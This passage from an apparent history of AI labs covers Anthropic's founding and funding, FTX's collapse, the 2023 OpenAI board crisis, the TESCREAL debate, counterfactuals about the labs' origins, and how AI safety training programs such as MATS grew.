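They began from the belief that powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular group builds it. The founders had unusually good grounds for this. In early 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI had measured how a language model's prediction error, L, changes with the computing power, C, spent on training it:

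L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89). The relation held over a more than millionfold range. The founders had published this curve, and anyone with enough chips and data could apparently follow it.

A new lab can make powerful AI arrive sooner, even if its arrival is inevitable. In 2021 only a handful of organizations could train a model like GPT-3, and Anthropic added one more, staffed by people who already knew how. If safety researchers mainly lack time, even a few months matter. Whether powerful AI is inevitable also depends partly on what the labs believe about one another, since none will stop if each assumes that the others won't. The rise of several other developers, including Chinese ones, has since made the founders' belief in inevitability look more plausible, but it doesn't show how fast those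 developers would have moved without the example of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The founders also held that serious safety research needs frontier models. Some abilities appear only above a certain size and with little warning, and a model has to be fairly capable before it can use human feedback on hard questions. When Anthropic raised its second funding round, it cited its own analysis of sudden changes in performance as a reason "for studying safety issues at scale."

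Critics answer that such research requires access to a large model, not ownership of one. Anthropic reported in the same announcement that it had made progress in reverse engineering small language models, which an academic group could have trained. But the leading labs of 2021 let outsiders do little more than send text to a model and read its replies, so outsiders couldn't study how changes in training affected its behavior. The founders therefore had a stronger case than some critics allow. Their case is a reason for a lab to stay close to the frontier, but it doesn't require the lab to push the frontier forward.

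Their third premise was that a careful leading lab can raise standards across the industry. Competitors may copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, and governments may take its advice more seriously because it builds the technology. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." Some evidence supports the premise. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months.

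Competition also puts pressure on the careful lab. Anthropic had trained a version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic lost a chance to be first, and its delay doesn't seem to have slowed anyone else. Rivals later copied Anthropic's written safety policy, which was easy to do, and Anthropic has since loosened some of its own commitments.

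Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on the founders staying more careful than their competitors. Shane Legg had relied on the same assumption in 2008, as had Altman when he set out to beat Google in 2015. By 2020, some of Altman's senior staff no longer wanted OpenAI to be first.

### The first $704 million

Anthropic's first investors were mostly people who cared about existential risk. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a first round, or Series A, of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn. In April 2022, when it had about 40 employees, it announced a Series B of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

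| Round | Amount | Investors with known ties to the communities | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Eric Schmidt, James McClave, some unnamed |
| Series B, 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | James McClave |

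Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and Singh, the head of engineering at FTX, were both effective altruists. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder from the same circles, is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. Schmidt and McClave don't fit the label. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google with broad interests in technology and defense. AI Business identified McClave only by his company, Infotech, and his investments don't show that he belonged to any of these communities.

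Anthropic did not publish how much each investor contributed, so the community's share can only be given as a range. FTX and Alameda supplied about $500 million, according to filings in FTX's bankruptcy. That was 86 percent of the Series B and 71 percent of the $704 million raised in both rounds. The other $204 million came from the remaining investors, including Schmidt, McClave and some who were not named. The community's share was therefore at least about 71 percent, and it could have been close to 100 percent if Schmidt, McClave and the unnamed investors contributed almost nothing.

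A more serious problem is that FTX's money may not belong in the count. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had joined the movement years before, and he said he would give nearly everything away. But prosecutors later argued that he had paid for investments like this one with his customers' deposits. If FTX's $500 million was its customers' money, the community supplied at most $204 million, or 29 percent of the total, though effective altruists still chose where the other 71 percent went.

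Community money was important to Anthropic for only about two years. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, nearly six times the total of the two early rounds.

### The end of the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT in 2012 when William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, suggested over lunch that he could do more good by earning a fortune and donating it. He worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then started Alameda in 2017 with other effective altruists and a large early loan from Tallinn. He started FTX in 2019. By early 2022 Forbes estimated his wealth at more than $20 billion, most of it in FTX and in cryptocurrency tokens that his own companies had created.

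Bankman-Fried was the kind of patron Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2002. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to protect humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety among its main causes. Nick Beckstead, previously of Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill was an adviser. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, often after short applications and quick decisions.

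The Future Fund lasted nine months. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token issued by FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX was about $8 billion short because Alameda had been spending customer deposits. The Future Fund's whole staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

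Some grantees had hired staff or left other jobs because they had been promised grants, and they now had no legal way of getting the money. Those who had already been paid risked having to return it. Under American law, a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover recent gifts, even from charities that accepted them in good faith, because the company got nothing of similar value in return. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several of the movement's main organizations, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sought to recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

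Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money and rescued some of their projects. This limited the damage but left the field more dependent on one couple, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. McCarthy and Zald had worried that outside donors would take control of a movement, but Bankman-Fried hardly interfered with his grantees. The harm came from losing his money, which no board or bylaws could prevent.

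The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to measure. Time reported in March 2023 that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues at Alameda had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, about his conduct as early as 2018. Critics also argued that a philosophy of maximizing good consequences had encouraged him to take enormous risks with other people's savings. Movement leaders answered that they had long condemned doing harm for the greater good. This is true, but they had also praised Bankman-Fried in public while knowing of some complaints. In surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities, members' satisfaction with the community fell by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Most of the public had barely heard of effective altruism before or after the collapse.

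### How Anthropic survived its largest investor

FTX had supplied 86 percent of Anthropic's second funding round, but FTX's collapse did the company almost no harm. Anthropic already had the cash, and the bankruptcy estate had no claim to it because FTX had received shares in return. The estate took over those shares. Amodei has said that he had enough doubts about Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares, so the estate gained no say in the company.

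FTX's administrators then sold its stake of just under 8 percent in Anthropic. In March 2024 they agreed to sell about two-thirds of it for $884 million. The largest buyer, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, took $500 million worth. The administrators sold the rest a few months later for about $452 million. They received $1.34 billion in total for an investment of $500 million, and the money went toward repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so the stake would probably now be worth tens of billions of dollars, even after years of dilution.

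### Four votes at OpenAI

The nonprofit's board still governed all of OpenAI, including the commercial arm, and a simple majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. The independent directors held no shares, and their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote, and on paper, few boards of large technology companies have had as much freedom to act.

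Three directors left during 2023, which brought the board down to six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which was the case after the departures.

In the fall Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and the other independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He did not tell Altman, because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, the chief technology officer. On November 16 Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing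 Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board announced the decision the next day. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had hindered the board's ability to do its job. The directors gave no examples then or in the days that followed, which turned out to be their worst mistake. Employees, investors and reporters came up with their own explanations instead, from a secret scientific breakthrough to a dispute over safety.

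### From dismissal to reinstatement

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers that ran its models, but the directors told Microsoft about the firing only minutes before announcing it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted Altman back. By Sunday night, talks over his return had failed, and the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft and offered jobs there to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

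More than 750 employees, nearly all of OpenAI's staff, signed a letter threatening to accept his offer unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, although her complaints had done much to start the process. Field reports that she had told the directors she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the firing. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Sutskever also signed. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

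Late on November 21, five days after the vote, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In concessions to the directors, Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not get his board seat back at first.

### Was it an effective altruist coup?

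Supporters of Altman soon blamed effective altruism. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Circumstantial evidence made the theory about effective altruism plausible. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures. Shear was worried about superintelligence and had talked of slowing AI development, and Yudkowsky had given him a small part in his Harry Potter novel.

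In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that contrasted OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. On the weekend after the firing, the directors spoke with the Amodeis about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes Toner as saying that she did not arrange the call and that she disagrees with Sutskever's recollection of the others' support. Nobody has published notes of the call, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

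Sutskever also recalled Toner telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The remark shocked them, but it followed from OpenAI's charter, which says the organization's primary duty is to humanity. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, though he thought the situation in November 2023 was nothing like that.

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and took the mission literally, but this alone doesn't establish why the board acted. They held two of the six votes and could not act without Sutskever, a scientist, and D'Angelo, the head of Quora. Neither man was known as an effective altruist, although D'Angelo had long-standing business ties to Moskovitz. Sutskever and Murati, both OpenAI executives, supplied the evidence against Altman.

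The directors' explanation has also stayed the same. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information and in some cases was "outright lying to the board," as Fortune (2024) reported. She gave these examples:

- The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.
- Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, though he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company.
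- He gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.
- After her paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

She repeated much of this under oath. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) covered live, jurors saw recorded testimony in which she described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. McCauley testified about resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events." Shivon Zilis, a former director who was close to Musk and had left before the firing, said that the entire board had been extremely concerned about not hearing about ChatGPT in advance. Her testimony is useful because she had no part in the decision and sent Altman a sympathetic message afterward, though by 2026 she was a witness for Musk's side.

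Not all of the examples are strong. ChatGPT was a new interface for a model much like one OpenAI had been selling for months, and few people at the company expected it to become famous. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement from which he did not profit. Sutskever admitted that he had believed Murati's stories without checking them, and he now thinks the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. Altman told the jury that he is an honest and trustworthy businessperson. According to Quartz (2026), he called his firing an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had offered little justification.

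People with no reason to protect the directors also denied that the dispute was about safety. Shear wrote during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's findings that the old board had acted within its powers, that it had done so because of a breakdown in trust and not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." OpenAI has never released the full report, and Zilis found that more concerning than anything else about the episode.

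The coup theory is therefore probably wrong. The directors already had the legal power they used, and no document made public so far shows them demanding a slower release, a different research program or anything else on the effective altruist agenda. Their beliefs may still have affected how far they would go. Directors who worry about the end of the world and own no shares are more willing than most to risk a company's value over a question of trust.

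### Why the board could not make its decision stick

The directors had every formal power they needed, but those powers would have meant little if OpenAI had lost its staff and computers, which the board did not control. Its researchers could leave, and Microsoft's offer meant that they could do so together without losing their livelihoods. Zilis recalled that Nadella described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them," which she took to mean complete control and found terrifying.

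The staff had money at stake as well. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly triple the figure from that spring. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner counted the sale among the reasons employees backed Altman. She also thought they had been told, falsely, that the only options were his immediate return or the company's destruction, and that some feared he would retaliate if they opposed him.

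Nobody can say how many people signed the letter for the money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. Sutskever voted to fire Altman despite holding about $4 billion in vested shares. But equity gave hundreds of people with different opinions of Altman a common interest in ending the crisis quickly, whether or not it was anyone's main motive, and bringing him back was the quickest way to do that.

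The directors also faced legal pressure. Toner told reporters in December 2023 that a company lawyer had warned them that they might breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that Toner considered this an intimidation tactic. The warning was doubtful because the directors' duty was to the mission, but they had only days to decide, and several had little board experience.

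The directors might have done better if they had explained themselves, secured Murati's public support and warned Microsoft. Murati testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted," and many employees seem to have agreed with her. Even so, any future board would also face employees who held shares in the company, and would also depend on Microsoft's computers.

Anthropic had already tried to guard against this kind of weakness with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in September 2023. The trustees own no shares and would gradually gain the right to choose most of the board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's employees also own shares, and Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power. If directors chosen by the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive, they could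 not make the staff stay any more than OpenAI's board could.

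## Whether the labs would have existed without these communities

By 2023, people from the futurist communities had helped to found, fund or govern DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but this doesn't show that the labs needed them. Critics of the communities usually trace the labs to a shared ideology. A simpler explanation is that the communities had money and contacts when few other people would back AGI. It is also possible that similar labs would have appeared without them once neural networks began to work.

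### The TESCREAL argument

The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, made the best-known case for the role of ideology. Torres wrote alongside leading transhumanists in the early 2010s and is now an "ardent apostate," according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). In 2023 the two introduced the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to help bring about the Singularity. Cosmists want people to merge with machines and remake the universe, and Ben Goertzel is the main example. Longtermists think improving the far future is a key moral priority.

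Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. They drew on the writings of leading figures, reporting about who funded whom, and histories of eugenics, as Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. From the 19th century, eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. California's forced sterilizations lasted from 1909 to 1979.
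2. In the 1990s, new genetic technology revived the ambition in another form. Parents or individuals might now choose improvements, and a single generation would be enough.
3. Transhumanism links the two periods. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
4. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or close to it. They share many members, a preoccupation with intelligence, and a belief that technology will bring either paradise or extinction.
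5. AGI is the most direct way to reach the paradise, so believers founded and funded companies to build it.
6. Engineers cannot test a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no defined job. The race therefore produces unsafe products, which mostly harm people who are already marginalized.

Some of the evidence is solid. Huxley did hold that office, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky each fit several of the labels. As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, Torres cites a 1996 message to the Extropians list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologized for the message and repudiated it in 2023, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Torres also cites, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a former effective altruist's report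 that the movement's leaders tested a scoring system that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

Most of the financial evidence is well-documented investments and grants, such as Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind and FTX's in Anthropic. Some links are much looser. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website that presents the paper's evidence, lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

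Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, and Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profit. But in *TESCREAL*, an entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, Torres maintains that the AGI race emerged "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia." Tracing these views back to eugenics can't establish that, even if the history is accurate, because an idea's origins don't show why someone acted on it decades later. That would take evidence about the founders' motives, and there is some. Sam Altman has invested heavily in longevity research and has written that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants. But in his 2015 emails to Musk, he argued for a new lab mainly on the grounds that somebody would build AGI and it should be someone other than Google.

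### Objections and replies

The most detailed rebuttal is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who believe one of these ideas as if they believed them all, although an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The people Torres groups together also disagree about what to do about AI. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths.

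Torres answers that this is a family quarrel among people "who share most everything else." Brennan partly agrees, and compares the two camps to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both accept elections and equal laws. But the shared premises alone can't explain why the lab exists if they led Altman to start it and Yudkowsky to campaign against it.

Another difficulty is how the group is defined. In 2023 Torres counted anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies" as a TESCREAList, a definition that requires no particular opinion about AGI. Torres later said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare don't count. The narrower definition is fairer to them, but it selects people partly by their interest in AGI, so membership can no longer explain that interest.

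Other critics object to the theory's history. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, call it a left-wing conspiracy theory that ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy. They argued against the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). The accusation of conspiracy is unfair, since the overlap in membership is public and can matter without anyone plotting. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that this is in the eye of the beholder, and that there are good reasons to be upset.

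Lazar is right about the missing strands. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres can reply that founders and funders set the goals, but they could not have achieved them without scientists such as Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who learned their methods at universities. Even the utopian ideas had other sources. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, by Boucher and McAvan, collects AI executives' praise for the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist who wrote about superintelligent machines looking after a society without money. Demis Hassabis has called the novels "formative" and the best picture of a future after AGI, and Dario Amodei has cited them too. Boucher and McAvan accept the TESCREAL label, but their evidence suggests that a future founder could have found the same hopes in novels.

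### Money when AGI was disreputable

The communities' money and contacts mattered most when AGI was an embarrassing subject. Goertzel's 2007 book on AGI described general intelligence as an unpopular topic, close to taboo. In a 2023 post reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman recalled that AGI had been "extremely outside the overton window" when DeepMind was looking for money, meaning that respectable people did not discuss it. DeepMind's founders went to a futurist conference in the hope of meeting an investor, which suggests that few investors were willing to fund them.

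This explanation fits resource mobilization theory well, since the fear and the hope had existed for years before anyone could afford a lab. It works less well after 2012, because by 2015 large companies were spending heavily to acquire AI labs and researchers. A nonprofit that planned to give its results away was harder to fund. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten recalled that in 2015 it was "kind of crazy" to expect any profit in AI, and that OpenAI's donors probably never expected to get their money back.

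### Labs without futurists

Google started a deep learning team in 2011, three years before it bought DeepMind. Facebook opened an AI lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of extinction. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors. None of this required a donor from the futurist communities. Graphics chips had made large networks affordable, the 2012 image-recognition result had shown that they worked, and advertising companies had plenty of money to fund them. In 2019 a co-inventor of the transformer helped found Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and raised money from ordinary venture funds.

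Most histories of the labs leave out these comparison cases, which make it very likely that powerful language models would have arrived without the communities, though not necessarily as soon. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but had not released it to the public. These other organizations also generally did not make AGI their declared purpose. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies like OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

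Altman expected competition. In an email to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does." He thought this would also make it harder for new efforts to get funded. The progress of Stability AI, a young company known for an image generator, is only partial evidence that language models were coming anyway, because by 2022 every developer could learn from what OpenAI had published.

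### A counterfactual test

A fairer way to compare the three explanations is to imagine each lab without one of the communities' contributions at a time: the people they recruited or introduced, their donors' money, or their ideas. Everything else stays the same, including the labs that already existed. Removing the people slightly overstates the communities' importance, because someone like Shane Legg might have gone into AI without ever joining a mailing list.

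Hassabis would probably have started something like DeepMind without these communities, but later or with other people, because he had wanted to build thinking machines since his years in video games. He would have lacked a co-founder without Legg, and a route to Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction. Thiel's $2.25 million was a small sum, but it would have been hard to replace in 2010. By 2013 Hassabis might have found a backer easily, or Google might have hired him. The lab's research would have changed least without the communities' ideas, since it came from neuroscience and academic machine learning. It is harder to judge whether the lab would have paid early attention to safety. Legg feared that AI could cause human extinction, but Mustafa Suleyman, who pushed hardest for an ethics board, did not share the belief that superintelligence was approaching.

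**OpenAI.** Open Philanthropy's grant arrived more than a year after OpenAI launched, and most of the original pledges came from technology investors, so the community's money can't have been decisive. Most of the people from the community also joined after the launch. Without Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI would probably have developed training from human feedback later, and ChatGPT might have come later or been worse. The community's ideas mattered more. Both Musk and Altman had taken up Bostrom's warnings before the launch. Altman also had another reason to be interested in AI. Hagey traces his turn toward "hard tech" at Y Combinator to Thiel's complaint that technological progress had stalled. If he hadn't feared AI, Altman might still have backed an AI company, but probably not a nonprofit meant to keep AGI out of Google's hands.

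Anthropic depended most on the communities' people. Without the Amodeis and the colleagues who shared their concerns, nobody would have led the departure from OpenAI. It is less clear that Anthropic needed the communities' money. Their donors supplied at least about 71 percent of its first $704 million, but the team that built GPT-3 could surely have attracted other investors by 2021, as Cohere did. Those investors would probably have wanted products sooner. Without the communities' ideas, some of the same people might still have left OpenAI, since Amodei reportedly wanted control of its research, but they would have had little reason to found a company organized around safety.

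In the table, high confidence means the documented dates and events make any other answer very unlikely, medium means they support one answer over the others, and low means they support little more than a guess.

| Lab | Without the people | Without the money | Without the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | A later start or different founders (medium) | A later or smaller start (medium) | Similar research, perhaps less concern for safety (low) |
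| OpenAI | Same launch, later work on human feedback (medium) | Same launch (high) | No nonprofit AGI lab in 2015 (medium) |
| Anthropic | No such company in 2021 (high) | A smaller or more commercial company (medium) | At most an ordinary competitor (medium) |

The test also understates the communities' total effect, because OpenAI was founded partly in reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic partly in reaction to OpenAI. If DeepMind had started three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have existed in a recognizable form. Google and Facebook would still have been building large neural networks, but fewer people would have been urging them to hurry.

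### Whether the warnings sped up AI

On February 3, 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many of OpenAI's people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai." He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Smoking Robot read the post as a counterattack, since Yudkowsky had been accusing Altman and his peers of endangering everyone. Later articles, including The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, cite Altman's praise as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence but offer no further evidence. Altman's 2015 blog posts and the accounts of Thiel's party are better evidence, and they support the specific claims. It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because Sutskever and the inventors of the transformer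 have a much stronger claim to that.

Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI mattered enormously but considers it a disaster. He has written that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival," and that nothing else the people involved did in their lives was as important. He blames those who launched the lab. Some effective altruists have pointed out that if the harm was that large, everyone who popularized the fear of AI bears a small share of the responsibility, and even a small share could outweigh all the good the safety movement has done.

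LessWrong members argued about this in the comments on *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*. One thought that OpenAI had sped up AI but that most of the people making progress had little understanding of the warnings. Another replied that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later, so the only real choice was whether anyone warned the world first. That reply doesn't address how much sooner AGI would arrive, and a few extra years would have been valuable to people who believed that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence.

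Defenders of these communities claim that the communities made the labs take safety seriously earlier than ordinary companies would have. DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety researchers by 2017, when their products posed little danger, and Facebook's lab did much less work on loss of control in those years. Outside the labs, Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The count doesn't show how much of the rise the communities caused, since the models also became more alarming.

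Silva, who accepts the TESCREAL account of the field's origins, considers much of this growth misdirected. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 mention race. Torres goes further, telling Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would leave humanity marginalized and eliminated. In the same article, Brennan, whose friends include Anthropic employees, described parties where half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct."

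Critics who say these communities accelerated AI are probably right about OpenAI. Fear of AI helped to create the lab, and ChatGPT pushed Google and others to release products faster. Defenders are probably also right that safety research started earlier than it otherwise would have, but the two effects are hard to separate. Training from human feedback was a safety project that also gave OpenAI a chatbot millions of people wanted to use. Whether the earlier safety research was worth the faster AI development depends on how well such methods work on systems far more capable than the ones their inventors studied.

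## How a volunteer community became a profession

Luke Muehlhauser was writing for LessWrong when the Singularity Institute took him on as an intern in the spring of 2011, and by the end of the year he was running it. He had no training for the job because nobody offered any, and a good series of posts was about the best credential an applicant could have. The institute had always paid its researchers, but volunteers did most of the recruiting, teaching and organizing. Over the next fifteen years, paid staff took over much of that work.

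The field stayed tiny for some time. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), who was around in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. For the summer of 2026, a single training program called MATS received 2,210 applications and made about 120 offers, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

### From forum reader to fellow

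Someone entering the field today can pass through most of these stages, though few people go through all of them.

| Stage | Started | Who gets in | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | 2009 and 2018 | Anyone can post on LessWrong; the Alignment Forum admits writers its members trust | Donors |
| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | Anyone can read its guides; advisers choose whom to speak to | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
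| University groups | About 2011 for effective altruism, about 2021 for AI safety | Students who turn up | Organizers' free time, later some grants |
| BlueDot courses | 2021 | Applicants with an interest and a few free hours a week | Donors |
| ARENA | About 2023 | Applicants who can already program | Donors |
| MATS | 2021 | About one applicant in 20 | Donors |
| Jobs | | People who pass the employer's own tests | Companies, donors and governments |

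The Alignment Forum is a specialist offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that people usually join by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong until existing members notice. Working on AI alignment professionally does not qualify a person for membership.

William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in Oxford and named it after the number of hours in a typical career. It publishes free guides, runs a job board and gives one-to-one advice. In its early years it was best known for encouraging people to earn money in order to give it away, the path Sam Bankman-Fried took. Later it ranked AI as the most pressing problem, and in 2025 it made AGI its main focus.

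Student groups reached people who had never heard of the forums. Members read texts such as *Superintelligence* together, and the keenest members ran the group the next year. BlueDot's courses grew out of one such project in Cambridge, which used a reading list by the researcher Richard Ngo. Participants do the reading alone and meet online every week in a small group with a facilitator. Thousands of people have taken the courses, so the courses are not very selective.

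ARENA is much more demanding. Participants spend several weeks in London building and training small neural networks, studying how they work internally, and writing tests for larger ones. Much of the early material came from a boot camp that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, ran in 2022.

MATS began as an offshoot of a Stanford group on existential risk. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, often someone from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For the summer of 2027, MATS offers each fellow $19,200, free housing and food, and $24,000 worth of computing.

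Almost all of the training is free for students, which makes the donors important. Transformer reports that a close-knit group of funders with ties to effective altruism supports both MATS and ARENA. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

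### Getting into MATS

Applications for the summer program rose from 1,184 in 2024 to 1,454 in 2025 and 2,210 in 2026. With about 120 offers, the admission rate in 2026 was a little over 5 percent, not far above Harvard's. The crowd is somewhat smaller than it looks, because about 26 percent of the 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

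A language model did the first screening in 2026 and removed people who clearly fell short. For the main research track, language models then graded the remaining applications, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

Score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

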